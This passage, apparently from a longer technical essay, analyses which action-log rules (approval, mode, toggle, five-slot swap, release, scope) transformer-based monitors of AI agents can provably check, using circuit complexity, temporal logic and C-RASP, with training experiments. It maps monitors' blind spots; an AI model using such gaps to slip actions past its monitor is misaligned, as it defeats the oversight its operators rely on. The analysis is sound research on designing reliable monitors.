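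A forward pass is one run of a network over its input. To show that a transformer recognises only languages in some class, theorists build, for each input length *n*, a circuit from that class that simulates the forward pass. We assume that the network stores each number in *c* log₂ *n* bits, for some constant *c*, and that its vectors have a fixed number of coordinates.

Most of the construction uses lookup tables. A function of *k* bits has a table with 2ᵏ rows. A circuit can implement this table in constant depth, using an AND gate for each row to test whether the input matches it and OR gates to combine the results. If *k* is *c* log₂ *n*, the table has *n*ᶜ rows, so a circuit can compute any function of a fixed number of these short numbers in constant depth and polynomial size.

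The circuit then imitates the network as follows.

1. At each position, a table turns the event and its position number into the starting vector.
2. For each pair of positions, a table turns one position's query and the other's key into a score. There are about *n*² pairs, and all these tables work side by side.
3. Another table turns each score into a positive weight.
4. For each position, the circuit adds up the weighted values from all the positions it attends to, adds up the weights, and divides the first sum by the second.
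5. A last table applies the small network that transforms each position's vector separately.

Step 4 is the only one that needs majority gates, because the sum depends on *n* numbers at once and a table for so many bits would have exponentially many rows. A majority gate can compare the sum with a target. In the simplest case the numbers are whole numbers below *n*ᶜ, so a bit worth 2ʲ can be wired to the gate 2ʲ times without making the circuit too large. Extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1 then shift the gate's threshold from half of its inputs to any chosen total *t*. With one such gate for each possible *t*, the sum is the largest *t* whose gate outputs 1. Floating-point numbers need a more careful construction, but the resulting circuit is in the same class.

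The five steps form a block whose depth does not depend on *n*, and the circuit for the whole network stacks one block per layer. If a block had fifteen levels, a network with eighty layers would become a circuit with 1,200 levels whether the log had ten events or ten million, though the longer log would need a wider circuit.

Unique hard attention is a simpler kind of attention that needs no majority gates. Each position takes the value from the single position with the highest score. A circuit can find that position by comparing every pair of scores and using an AND gate to check which score beats all the others. This requires no addition, so the circuit stays in AC0. Networks in practice use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Theorists also study average hard attention, which averages the values from all positions that tie for the highest score.

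### What the theorems assume

Michael Hahn's *Theoretical limitations of self-attention in neural sequence models* (2020) proved the first influential limits on what transformers can compute. For hard attention, Hahn showed that fixing a small fraction of the input symbols can make the output depend on only a bounded number of the others. Whether a log contains an odd number of toggles depends on every remaining symbol, so no hard-attention transformer can compute it at all lengths. For softmax attention, he showed that changing one symbol, other than the last, changes the output by an amount at most proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the input length. One extra toggle reverses the correct answer, so the network's confidence must fall towards 50% as logs get longer.

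The second result does not rule out that the network gives the right answer by only a tiny margin. It also assumes that no part of the network can magnify small differences without limit. Layer normalisation, a common step that rescales vectors, may violate this assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that layer normalisation can drastically change a transformer's expressive power, depending on how theorists model it.

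Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal language recognition by hard attention transformers*, proved that transformers with unique hard attention recognise only languages in AC0. The result holds for numbers of any precision, even though one number with unlimited digits can encode a whole log. With a single attention head, each layer combines a position's vector with just one other, so after *L* layers a vector depends on at most 2ᴸ input positions. If the number of layers is fixed, the number of values a vector can take is polynomial in the input length *n*. An AC0 circuit can therefore give each value a label of O(log *n*) bits and use lookup tables on the labels instead of computing with the long numbers.

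For softmax attention, the bound depends on precision. With a constant number of bits per number, a transformer again recognises only languages in AC0, and it can't spread its attention evenly over a long input. With a number of bits proportional to log *n*, the bound rises to TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The parallelism tradeoff* (2023). *Transformers in uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2025) extends the TC0 bound to numbers whose bit count grows as fast as a power of *n*, and to average hard attention with no rounding. So storing a network's numbers in 64 bits instead of 16 would not let it recognise languages outside TC0.

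| Attention | Bits per number | Every language it recognises is in |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any number | AC0 |
| Softmax or average hard | Constant | AC0 |
| Softmax or average hard | Proportional to log *n* | TC0 |

These are upper bounds, so no weights make the network exact on a rule outside the class, and there may be no suitable weights for a rule inside it either. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that there are AC0 languages that no transformer with unique hard attention can recognize. For softmax attention, they report that the bounds are essentially tight, but only if the size of the vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input. A deployed model has vectors of fixed size, so a TC0 circuit doesn't automatically translate into weights for it. The bounds apply to a single forward pass, not to a model that writes down intermediate steps and reads them back.

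### Counting, matching and copying

Approval, the rule that no deletion may happen without an earlier approval, is in AC0. For each deletion, an OR gate checks whether any earlier event was an approval, and an AND gate combines the results. The mode rule needs one more step. A sending event breaks it if an earlier event switched the mode to "restricted" and no event in between switched it back. A circuit can test all earlier events at once, so its depth is still constant.

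The copy rule is context-sensitive but also in AC0. Suppose the log contains the approved command, then a marker, then the executed command. The circuit tries every position *p* for the marker in parallel. For each one, it compares the first symbol of the log with the first symbol after *p*, the second with the second after *p*, and so on. These comparisons can all run at once because none depends on another and a circuit, unlike a pushdown machine, has direct access to every position.

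The toggle rule, which forbids the agent to act while a lock has been toggled an odd number of times, is in TC0. For each *k*, a majority gate with suitable padding tests whether there have been at least *k* toggles. There have been exactly *k* toggles if the test succeeds for *k* and fails for *k* + 1, so the circuit only needs to check whether this happens for some odd *k*.

No AC0 circuit can solve this problem, which is known as parity. Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984) proved this without relying on any conjecture, by fixing most of the inputs at random. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0, which makes its output constant. A gate with few inputs probably has almost all of them fixed. One can then rewrite two neighbouring levels of AND and OR gates in the opposite order and merge one of them with the next level, which reduces the depth by one. Repeating the procedure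 a constant number of times leaves a circuit that depends on only a few of the inputs that are still free. But the parity of the free inputs depends on all of them, so the original circuit could not have computed parity.

Majority, the problem of deciding whether a string of *n* bits contains more than *n*/2 ones, is also outside AC0. The release rule is too, because majority reduces to it. Any string of *n* bits can be turned into a log that starts with *n*/2 acquisitions, then has a release for every 1 and an unrelated event for every 0. This log breaks the rule exactly when the string has more than *n*/2 ones. The rule is in TC0, because a TC0 circuit can compare the numbers of releases and acquisitions in every prefix.

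A transformer can implement this comparison. In the first layer, each position averages over itself and all earlier positions, counting a release as +1, an acquisition as −1 and anything else as 0. The average is positive exactly when releases outnumber acquisitions up to that point. A second layer averages the resulting flags to check whether this has ever happened. The network can distinguish the smallest positive average from zero with a number of bits proportional to log *n*. Two layers are therefore enough to check a rule that no finite-state machine can check.

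The scope rule requires permissions to close in the reverse order of opening. To check it, the circuit first counts how many permissions are open after each event. If *h* permissions were open just before one closes, the matching opening must be the latest earlier event that raised the count to *h*. The circuit finds that event by checking all earlier positions at once, then checks that the two permission types match. The counting needs majority gates, and no step needs anything more powerful, so the rule is in TC0. It is not in AC0, because with only one type of permission it is the same as the release rule, which is outside AC0.

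### Swaps among five slots

The swap rule forbids the agent to publish slot one while that slot holds the secret. A machine with only six states can check this rule, but it is the hardest of the four regular rules for circuits to check.

An NC1 circuit can check it. Any stretch of the log rearranges the five slots in one of 120 ways, so seven bits are enough to record the rearrangement. A small circuit can combine the rearrangements of two neighbouring stretches into one. The full circuit combines single events into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, and handles a million events in twenty rounds. The method works for every regular language, because each stretch of input maps each state of a finite-state machine to a state of the same machine.

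David Barrington proved in 1989 that the swap rule, or strictly the problem of multiplying permutations of five objects, is as hard as anything in NC1. His proof turns any NC1 circuit into a series of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and rearranges the five objects in one of two ways depending on its value. Together, the instructions leave the objects in their original order if the circuit outputs 0, and move all five in a single cycle σ if it outputs 1.

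A circuit that only reads one input bit needs a single instruction, which applies σ if the bit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. Adding σ to the end of a circuit's series for σ⁻¹, the reverse of σ, negates the circuit. If the original circuit outputs 1, σ⁻¹ and σ cancel, and if it outputs 0, only σ remains.

The AND gate is the heart of the proof. Take a series for the first input that produces σ, and one for the second input that produces a different cycle τ. Then run four series in this order:

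> first input with σ, second input with τ, first input with σ⁻¹, second input with τ⁻¹.

If the first input is 0, the first and third series do nothing, and τ and τ⁻¹ cancel. If the second input is 0, σ and σ⁻¹ cancel. If both inputs are 1, the result is σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹, the commutator of σ and τ. With five slots, the commutator can be another cycle through all five. For example, suppose σ moves the slots' contents 1→2→3→4→5→1 and τ moves them 1→3→5→4→2→1. Applied from left to right, the four steps move them 1→3→2→5→4→1. Renumbering the slots turns this cycle into any other five-slot cycle, so the result can serve as the input to the next gate. OR gates can be built from AND and NOT gates.

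Each level of AND gates makes the series at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth *d* needs at most 4ᵈ instructions. At depth *c* log₂ *n*, this bound is *n*²ᶜ, which is polynomial. The last step is to write each rearrangement as a few swaps. If the secret starts in slot one, and the agent performs all the swaps and then publishes slot one, the log breaks the rule exactly when the circuit outputs 0. An exact monitor for the swap rule could therefore evaluate any NC1 circuit after a very simple translation. If the monitor were a TC0 circuit, every NC1 language would be in TC0.

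The construction fails with fewer than five slots. In the toggle rule, the order of events makes no difference, so a commutator always has no effect and even one AND gate is impossible. With three slots, order matters, but every commutator is a rotation of the three slots. Rotations can be done in any order with the same result, so the commutator of two rotations has no effect and the construction breaks down at the next level of gates. With four slots it breaks down one level later. A group of rearrangements in which repeated commutators always run out like this is called solvable. The group for five slots is not solvable: the commutators of its even rearrangements generate all the even rearrangements again. (The same fact explains why there is no general formula with roots for equations of degree five.)

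When the group is solvable, a circuit can replace the long chain of events with a few rounds of counting. If three slots are numbered 0, 1 and 2, every swap moves the secret from slot *x* to slot *a* − *x*, modulo 3, where *a* depends on the swap. After swaps with values *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, the secret is in slot *a*₃ − *a*₂ + *a*₁ − *x*, modulo 3. To find its position after any number of swaps, a circuit only has to determine the sign of each term, which depends on whether an even or odd number of swaps come after it, and then add the terms modulo 3. TC0 circuits can do both. A similar calculation with one more round works for four slots.

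A three-slot or four-slot version of the swap rule is in TC0, while the five-slot version is in TC0 only if all of NC1 is. Barrington and Thérien extended the result to all regular languages. A language whose machine contains a non-solvable group is as hard as anything in NC1, and the rest are in TC0. A developer can't tell the two kinds apart by counting states. A machine that counts to a thousand has many more states than the swap machine, but its language is much easier for a circuit.

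### Two rankings that cross

| Rule | Place in the Chomsky hierarchy | Place among circuit classes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, mode | Regular | AC0 |
| Toggle | Regular | TC0, outside AC0 |
| Swap | Regular | As hard as anything in NC1 |
| Release, scope | Context-free | TC0, outside AC0 |
| Copy | Context-sensitive | AC0 |
| Code | Undecidable | In none of these classes |

The copy rule is two levels above the toggle rule in the Chomsky hierarchy but one class below it among circuits. The circuit ordering is certain because the toggle rule computes parity, which is provably outside AC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the swap rule is also harder for circuits than the scope rule, despite being lower in the Chomsky hierarchy.

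Premise 3 therefore fails for transformers. The two-layer network for the release rule recognises a language that is not regular. But transformers with unique hard attention or constant precision cannot recognise every regular language, because they cannot check the toggle rule at all lengths. Transformers with softmax attention and logarithmic precision also cannot recognise every regular language if TC0 and NC1 differ. If the two classes are equal, these transformers may still be unable to, because a circuit for the swap rule would not guarantee that some setting of a transformer's weights implements it.

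Premise 4 says that no setting of the weights computes a rule above the network's rung, which has no clear meaning for an architecture without a rung. One can replace it with the claim that no setting of the weights computes a rule outside the circuit class that bounds the architecture. This claim is a theorem for each row of the table on attention and precision. It leads to different advice about monitors, because it does not rule out that a transformer can check the scope or copy rules, but it raises doubts about whether one can check the swap rule, which would seem safe based on the Chomsky hierarchy.

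### Is TC0 smaller than NC1?

Complexity theorists generally expect that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed the question as open on 10 August 2026. According to the entry, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth *d* needs at least about *n* to the power 1 + *c*⁻ᵈ wires to compute parity, where *c* is about 2.41. At depth five the exponent is only about 1.012, so the bound is barely more than linear. But Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a seemingly small improvement in the constant would be enough to separate the classes. The bound would have to hold for every *c* greater than 1, and for a problem as hard as all of NC1 rather than for parity.

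One obstacle to proving that TC0 is smaller than NC1 is that TC0 circuits seem able to compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can tell apart from random ones. Razborov and Rudich showed that many standard methods for proving that a function needs large circuits would yield such a test if they worked against a class that can compute pseudorandom functions. A proof must therefore either avoid these methods or break the pseudorandom functions.

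AI systems settled so many old problems in the autumn of 2026 that a question still open in August needs rechecking. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The next day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that theoretical computer science might have advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. His index of the results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes a proof that parity is outside QAC0, a quantum relative of AC0, but no proof that TC0 differs from NC1.

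Three later results are closer to the subject but do not resolve it. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It proves that polynomial-size circuits that add and multiply numbers cannot compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, so the result does not imply that any Boolean classes are separate.

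The second result was part of OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a consequence that the company had not pointed out: the size of a Boolean circuit that checks whether all items in a list are different must grow faster than the length of the list. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplied a computer-checked translation of the bound to ordinary Boolean circuits. The new bound is the length of the input times a small power of its logarithm, whereas separating TC0 from NC1 needs a bound larger than every polynomial. Even a much stronger bound for this problem could not separate the two classes, because a constant-depth circuit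 can compare every pair of items at once, which puts the problem in AC0.

The third result removed support for some limits on neural networks. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables, takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant *c* above zero. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than *n*. The algorithm also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, which was the basis for arguments that no method can compute attention in much less than quadratic time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, so these limits on speed are unproven, not refuted. The AC0 and TC0 bounds and Barrington's theorem never depended on the hypothesis.

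Experts disagree about how soon AI will answer the hardest questions. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (25 November 2026) that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Fortnow responded to such hopes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). He does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine, because it would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including a neural network with any possible set of weights. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself settle the swap rule, since both TC0 and NC1 are contained in P. But Aaronson's forecast is based on the sudden progress in proving lower bounds, and if he is right, TC0 and NC1 may soon be separated.

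If TC0 equals NC1, circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the swap rule. It would still be unclear whether a transformer with fixed-size vectors could simulate those circuits, or whether training would produce suitable weights. A developer who wants an exact monitor for the swap rule has no reason to rely on TC0 equalling NC1, because a program with six states can already compute the rule.

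### Limits that need no conjecture

It is hard to find a useful rule that a transformer with softmax attention and logarithmic precision provably cannot check. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even shown that TC0 differs from PTIME, the class of all problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. As far as anyone has proved, constant-depth circuits might be able to check every rule that an ordinary efficient program can check.

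Provable limits do exist for harder rules. Suppose each program submitted under the code rule comes with a memory limit no larger than the length of the log. It is then decidable whether the program would ever open a network connection, because the program has only finitely many configurations. But this problem is as hard as any that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Uniform TC0 circuits can solve only problems that need at most a logarithmic amount of memory, and a classical theorem proves that logarithmic memory is strictly less powerful than polynomial memory. So no transformer covered by the TC0 bound can check the rule exactly in one forward pass. This result has limited practical interest, since no known program can check the rule efficiently either.

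In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu proved the first unconditional limits on transformers with several layers that apply to an easy task. The input is a starting value and *L* functions written as tables. The network has to look up the value in the first table, look up the result in the second, and so on until the last. For any constant *L*, a decoder with *L* layers needs a width that grows as a power of *n* to do this. A decoder is a transformer in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in current language models and in any monitor that reads a growing log. Width here combines the number of attention heads, the size of the vectors and the precision.

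Their proof treats parts of the input as players in a communication game. Each player knows its own part and may receive messages only from players earlier in the order, and the network's width limits how much information a message can carry. If the messages are too short, the players eventually cannot distinguish two inputs that have different answers. The proof depends on each position attending only to earlier ones, as in a decoder. For encoders, in which every position may attend to every other, Kolaitis and Sengupta report that similar bounds would imply new lower bounds for a class of constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. Chen, Peng and Wu also proved that there is a task that is hard for decoders but that a much smaller and shallower encoder can solve.

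Their theorem applies most naturally to monitors that check chains of references. Suppose an agent may use a credential only if it traces back, through a fixed number of delegation tables, to an approved user. A decoder with as many layers as there are tables may need to be very wide to follow the chain, but one extra layer makes the task exponentially easier. The theorem helps a developer choose a depth for a known number of lookups, but it does not identify a single task that no fixed-depth transformer can do.

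Chen, Peng and Wu's bound does not cover the swap rule. The bound applies when the number of steps is fixed and the tables grow. Each step of the swap rule acts on only five slots, so its table is tiny, and the difficulty comes from the number of steps, which grows with the length of the log. The argument that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision cannot implement an exact swap monitor therefore still depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

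## Which temporal rules attention can express

Circuit classes distinguish between regular rules, but they give only an upper bound on what a transformer can compute. For some simplified kinds of transformer, theorists have found exactly which languages a suitable setting of the weights can recognise. They describe these languages in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, which engineers also use to write many monitoring rules. This logic divides the regular languages more finely than the Chomsky hierarchy does, and the results do not depend on any conjecture about circuits.

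### Once, previously and since

A formula of the logic is true or false at each position in a log. The simplest formulas name an event, so "delete" is true at exactly the positions where the agent deletes something. Formulas combine through "and", "or" and "not", and three operators look back in time:

- "once φ" is true if φ is true at some earlier position.
- "previously φ" is true if φ is true at the position immediately before.
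- "φ since ψ" is true if ψ is true at some earlier position and φ is true at every position in between.

"Earlier" excludes the current position. To judge a whole log, we evaluate the formula just after the last event. The approval rule is then:

> not once (delete and not once approve)

This forbids any deletion that has no approval before it. The mode rule needs "since". If "open" is the event that lifts the restricted mode, the rule is:

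> not once (send and ((not open) since restrict))

"Since" can replace the other two operators. "Once φ" is the same as "true since φ", and "previously φ" is the same as "false since φ", because "false" can hold at every position in between only if there are none. The logic also has operators for the future, but Gabbay and colleagues proved in 1980 that "since" alone defines every language the full logic does. An ordinary program can monitor any such formula with one bit per operator. For "φ since ψ", the bit after each event is 1 if ψ is true at that event, or if φ is true there and the bit was already 1.

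### Star-free languages

The full logic defines exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without the star for unlimited repetition. A language usually written with a star can still be star-free. For example, the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on can be described without a star as those that begin with a, end with b and contain neither aa nor bb. The language of even-length strings of a's is not star-free.

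For machines, the condition is that repeating a sequence of events never takes the machine through a cycle of two or more states. The mode rule meets this condition because any sequence that contains a mode switch leaves the machine in the mode of the last switch, so repeating the sequence changes nothing. The toggle rule fails because repeated toggles alternate between two states. The swap rule also fails, because repeating "swap 1,2" moves the secret back and forth. The toggle and swap rules are both regular, but no formula of linear temporal logic expresses either one.

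*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that transformers with unique hard attention recognize exactly the same class. In the paper's model, each position attends only to earlier positions, ties go to the most recent one, and the network has no other positional information. One layer can compute "φ since ψ". Each position attends to the latest earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false, and the formula is true if ψ is true there. For the mode rule, each "send" attends to the latest mode switch in the first layer, and the second layer checks whether that switch was "restrict" for any "send".

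To prove the converse, they showed that all the numbers such a network computes come from a finite set, so a formula can describe when each number occurs. Hard attention can therefore implement an exact monitor for the mode rule but not for the toggle or swap rule, however many layers the network has.

Most transformers in use let a position attend to itself as well as to earlier ones. Without information about positions, a hard-attention network of this kind can't distinguish an event from the same event repeated immediately, so it can't enforce a rule that requires two approvals before a deletion.

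### Soft attention and rounding

Language models use softmax attention and store each number in a fixed number of bits. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) proved that transformers with these two properties recognise exactly the languages definable by formulas whose only temporal operator is "once". They assumed that the network rounds every result, each position attends only to strictly earlier ones, and there are no positional encodings.

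By their test, a regular language belongs to this fragment if and only if its smallest machine never returns to a state it has left. The machine for the approval rule passes, since it moves from waiting to either "approved" or the alarm and stays there. The machines for the mode, toggle and swap rules can return to earlier states, so those rules are outside the fragment.

A layer can implement "once approve" by having each position give equal weight to all earlier approvals and no weight to other events. The result is 1 if there was an approval and 0 otherwise. But when there are many approvals, each one's weight rounds to zero, and the result is 0, as if there had been none. Li and Cotterell fix this with a second layer. The table shows the fix for a network with unrealistically low precision, whose weights round to zero when it attends to more than one position at a time.

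| | approve | read | approve | read | approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this event an approval? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First attempt at "once approve" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are both rows above 1? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Once" applied to the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is either attempt 1? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first attempt fails at the fourth event, after two approvals. The third row marks each approval from which the network could still attend to an earlier one. There are never too many marked approvals to attend to, so the second attempt is reliable. The second attempt detects whether there have been at least two approvals, and the first covers the case of exactly one.

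Rounding also explains why these networks can't express more than "once" allows. A sum of rounded weights stops being informative beyond some size, so the network can count only up to a fixed threshold. Nesting "once" can do the same. For example, "once (approve and once approve)" means there have been at least two approvals.

Formulas whose only temporal operator is "once" cannot express the mode rule. Suppose a log repeats "restrict, open" *K* times and then sends a message, which is allowed. Adding one more "restrict" just before the message makes it a violation. Li and Cotterell's proof implies that no formula with at most *K* nested "once" operators can distinguish the two logs. Such a formula can check for patterns such as a restriction followed later by an opening and then another restriction, but both logs contain every such pattern up to length *K*. A hard-attention network can distinguish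 them because its tie-breaking picks out the latest switch.

This limit may be very remote in practice. Translating a network into a formula can require nesting "once" as many times as there are positions the network can attend to, which is more than 10³⁷ with ordinary 32-bit numbers. The theorem rules out a monitor that checks the mode rule exactly on logs of every length, but not one that is correct on every log an agent will ever produce.

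### What positional encodings change

Real transformers usually receive some information about where each event is in the log, through positional encodings. If an encoding repeats with a fixed period, a formula can also test, for instance, whether a position is even, which makes it possible to recognise strings of a's with even length. The toggle rule still cannot be expressed, because other events can come between the toggles, so the parity of a position does not determine whether the number of toggles is even or odd. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that hard-attention transformers with periodic encodings recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0, a class that excludes both the toggle rule and the swap rule.

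Most current language models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the attention score depends on the distance between them. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, note that the usual angles never repeat exactly. They proved that these encodings let a network look back a fixed number of steps, but only on inputs up to a length that depends on the network's numerical precision. The network can therefore express the operator "previously" on logs of limited length.

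Li and Cotterell (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that local attention, which restricts each position to a short window of recent events, provides the "previously" operator at every length. This operator is enough for the mode rule if the log contains only mode switches and messages, because the first violation is then always a "restrict" immediately followed by a "send". It is not enough if unrelated events can come in between. The machine for the rule then has two states that can reach each other, and the same unrelated event leaves both unchanged. Li and Cotterell showed that no language definable with "once" and "previously" has such a machine.

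Positional encodings can make a network worse at remembering an early event. Jerad and colleagues trained transformers to recognise strings that begin with a, using strings of at most 40 symbols, and tested them on lengths up to 500. Without encodings, the networks made no errors up to a length of 470.5 on average. With conventional rotary encodings, the average was between 146.9 and 402.9, depending on the choice of angles. A monitor that has to remember an approval from the start of a long log has a similar task.

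The negative results for the mode rule assume fixed precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax attention can simulate most kinds of hard attention using positional encodings or other techniques. A transformer whose precision grows with the length of the log may therefore be able to look up the latest mode switch.

### Counting with C-RASP

The release rule is not regular, so no formula of linear temporal logic expresses it. It needs a notation that can count. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, introduced C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs they could translate into softmax transformers that work at every length. A program computes true-or-false values and whole numbers at each position. It can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. Their example for balanced brackets contains a program for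 the release rule:

```
A(i) = number of acquisitions up to position i
R(i) = number of releases up to position i
V(i) = R(i) > A(i)
C(i) = number of positions up to i where V is true
OK(i) = (C(i) = 0)
```

The last line is true if releases have never outnumbered acquisitions. The program does the same calculation as the two-layer network for this rule, except that the network compared averages instead of counts. The program has depth 2 because *C* counts positions where a comparison of other counts is true.

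Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) made the correspondence exact in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*. Softmax transformers recognise the same languages as C-RASP if they round their numbers to fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention, and a program of depth *k* corresponds to a network with *k* layers. Networks that also round those sums match only the "once" fragment, so the ability to monitor the release rule at all lengths depends on leaving the sums unrounded. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), the networks need no more than two vector coordinates per program variable, plus a constant number.

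Some of C-RASP's limits follow directly from its definition. Each count depends only on the previous counts and the latest event, so a program is a monitor with a fixed number of counters, which is not enough for the scope or copy rule. C-RASP also cannot express the toggle rule. In a log that consists only of toggles, each count eventually either stops growing or goes up by one with every toggle. Every comparison therefore eventually stops changing its answer, while the correct answer keeps alternating. The same argument, applied to a log that repeats a single swap, shows that C-RASP cannot express the swap rule either.

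### Why depth matters

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang also proved that more layers always let a transformer of this kind recognise more languages. Their example is the set of strings made of exactly *k* alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's. The shallowest transformer of this kind that can recognise it has *k* layers. A rule that an agent must alternate between drafting and review a fixed number of times has this form.

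The proof treats a string as a path on a grid, with one step to the right for each a and one step up for each b. The innermost comparisons in a formula divide the grid along straight lines. A large enough grid contains a rectangle that none of these lines crosses, and each comparison has the same result everywhere inside it. For strings whose variable part stays inside the rectangle, the proof can therefore remove one level of counting from the formula. Repeating this leaves a formula with a single level, which depends only on how many a's and b's the variable part contains, not their order. But two strings with the same totals can have different numbers of blocks, so the formula must be wrong about one of them.

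The theorem also implies that C-RASP cannot express the mode rule. Suppose a program of some depth *d* could check the rule. It could then determine at every position which mode came last, and one more level of counting would give the number of mode changes. A program of depth *d* + 1 could therefore recognise any number of alternating blocks, which the theorem rules out.

| Rule | Softmax attention, everything rounded ("once" only) | Unique hard attention (full temporal logic) | Softmax attention, sums not rounded (C-RASP) |
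|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mode | No | Yes | No |
| Toggle, swap | No | No | No |
| Release | No | No | Yes |
| Scope, copy, code | No | No | No |

All three columns assume a network without positional encodings and require it to be exactly correct on inputs of every length. Premise 3, that each architecture matches one level of the Chomsky hierarchy, fails again. C-RASP can express the release rule, which is context-free, but not the mode rule, which a machine with three states can check. It can also express the set of strings with *n* a's, then *n* b's, then *n* c's, which is not context-free. Limiting how many permissions may be open at once makes the scope rule star-free, which changes its entry in the middle column. The limit doesn't help in the first column, because a machine that tracks permissions as they open and close must return to earlier states.

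Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang tested the prediction about depth on trained networks with one to ten layers. The networks had to predict which symbols could come next at each position, a slightly easier task for which *k* layers should be enough for *k* + 2 blocks. The training strings had 201 to 250 symbols, and the test strings had up to 400. Accuracy was the share of strings in which every prediction was right. With six blocks, it was 37% for three layers and 100% for four, as predicted. The deepest networks matched the prediction less well. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks, but the trained network reached only 62%.

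### Training on both sides of the boundary

Li and Cotterell (2025) tested whether the "once" fragment also predicts what transformers learn. They chose twelve languages, five inside the fragment and seven outside, and for each one trained fifteen transformers, using five random seeds at each of three learning rates. The transformers had five layers and no positional encodings, and each was trained for a million steps. The training strings had at most 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500. They counted a language as learned if at least one run made no errors on the test strings.

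| Language | In the fragment? | Best run (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | No | 83.3 | 53.6 |
| Even number of b's | No | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| Balanced brackets, at most two deep | No | 83.4 | 64.2 |
| ab repeated | No | 87.7 | 71.5 |
| An a immediately followed by a b | No | 62.1 | 57.9 |
| No b₀ before the last a, no b₁ after it | No | 90.0 | 71.1 |
| Ends with b | No | 64.8 | 57.3 |
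| An a with a b somewhere after it | Yes | 100 | 98.3 |
| Contains an a | Yes | 100 | 88.8 |
| No b₀ before the first a, no b₁ after it | Yes | 100 | 97.3 |
| The same with two successive landmarks | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Begins with b | Yes | 100 | 99.4 |

The prediction was right for all twelve. The most informative comparison is between the rules about the first a and the last a, which are mirror images. The rule about the first a resembles the approval rule, with a as the approval and b₀ as a deletion. The rule about the last a depends on the most recent event of a certain kind, like the mode rule. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, had at least one perfect run on every language, so the training data was not the obstacle.

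But the theorem can't explain the failures, because it depends on attention weights rounding to zero, and Li and Cotterell point out that this never happens with 32-bit numbers at the lengths they tested. A two-layer C-RASP program can recognise equal blocks of a's and b's, so suitable weights very probably existed for that language, but training did not find them. Other researchers had reported that transformers can learn a similar language with three blocks, and Li and Cotterell suggest that the results may differ because their own test strings were longer. The results are therefore better evidence about training than about what the weights could represent.

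Training may not produce an exact monitor even for a rule inside the fragment. "Contains an a" is about the simplest rule that requires a monitor to remember anything, yet the average run got 11% of the test strings wrong. A developer who trained only once could easily end up with an inexact monitor.

In a second experiment, Li and Cotterell trained transformers to generate strings and counted how often the next symbol was a permitted one. For the rule about the last a, the best run reached 98.3%. But when they tried to read the state of each rule's finite-state machine from the network's internal vectors, the states overlapped for this rule, while they were cleanly separated for the rules about the first a and the two landmarks. The network seems to have learned an approximation that is usually right without tracking the state.

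## What a network with bounded memory can track

Premise 3 fails for transformers, but recurrent networks are more natural candidates for a single level of the Chomsky hierarchy, because they update a state after each symbol, as a finite-state machine does. They also suit monitoring, because processing each new event takes the same amount of computation however long the log is, whereas a transformer compares each new event with all the earlier ones. Yet theorists have placed recurrent networks at both the lowest and the highest levels, depending on what they assume about the numbers in the state.

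### A stack in the digits of one number

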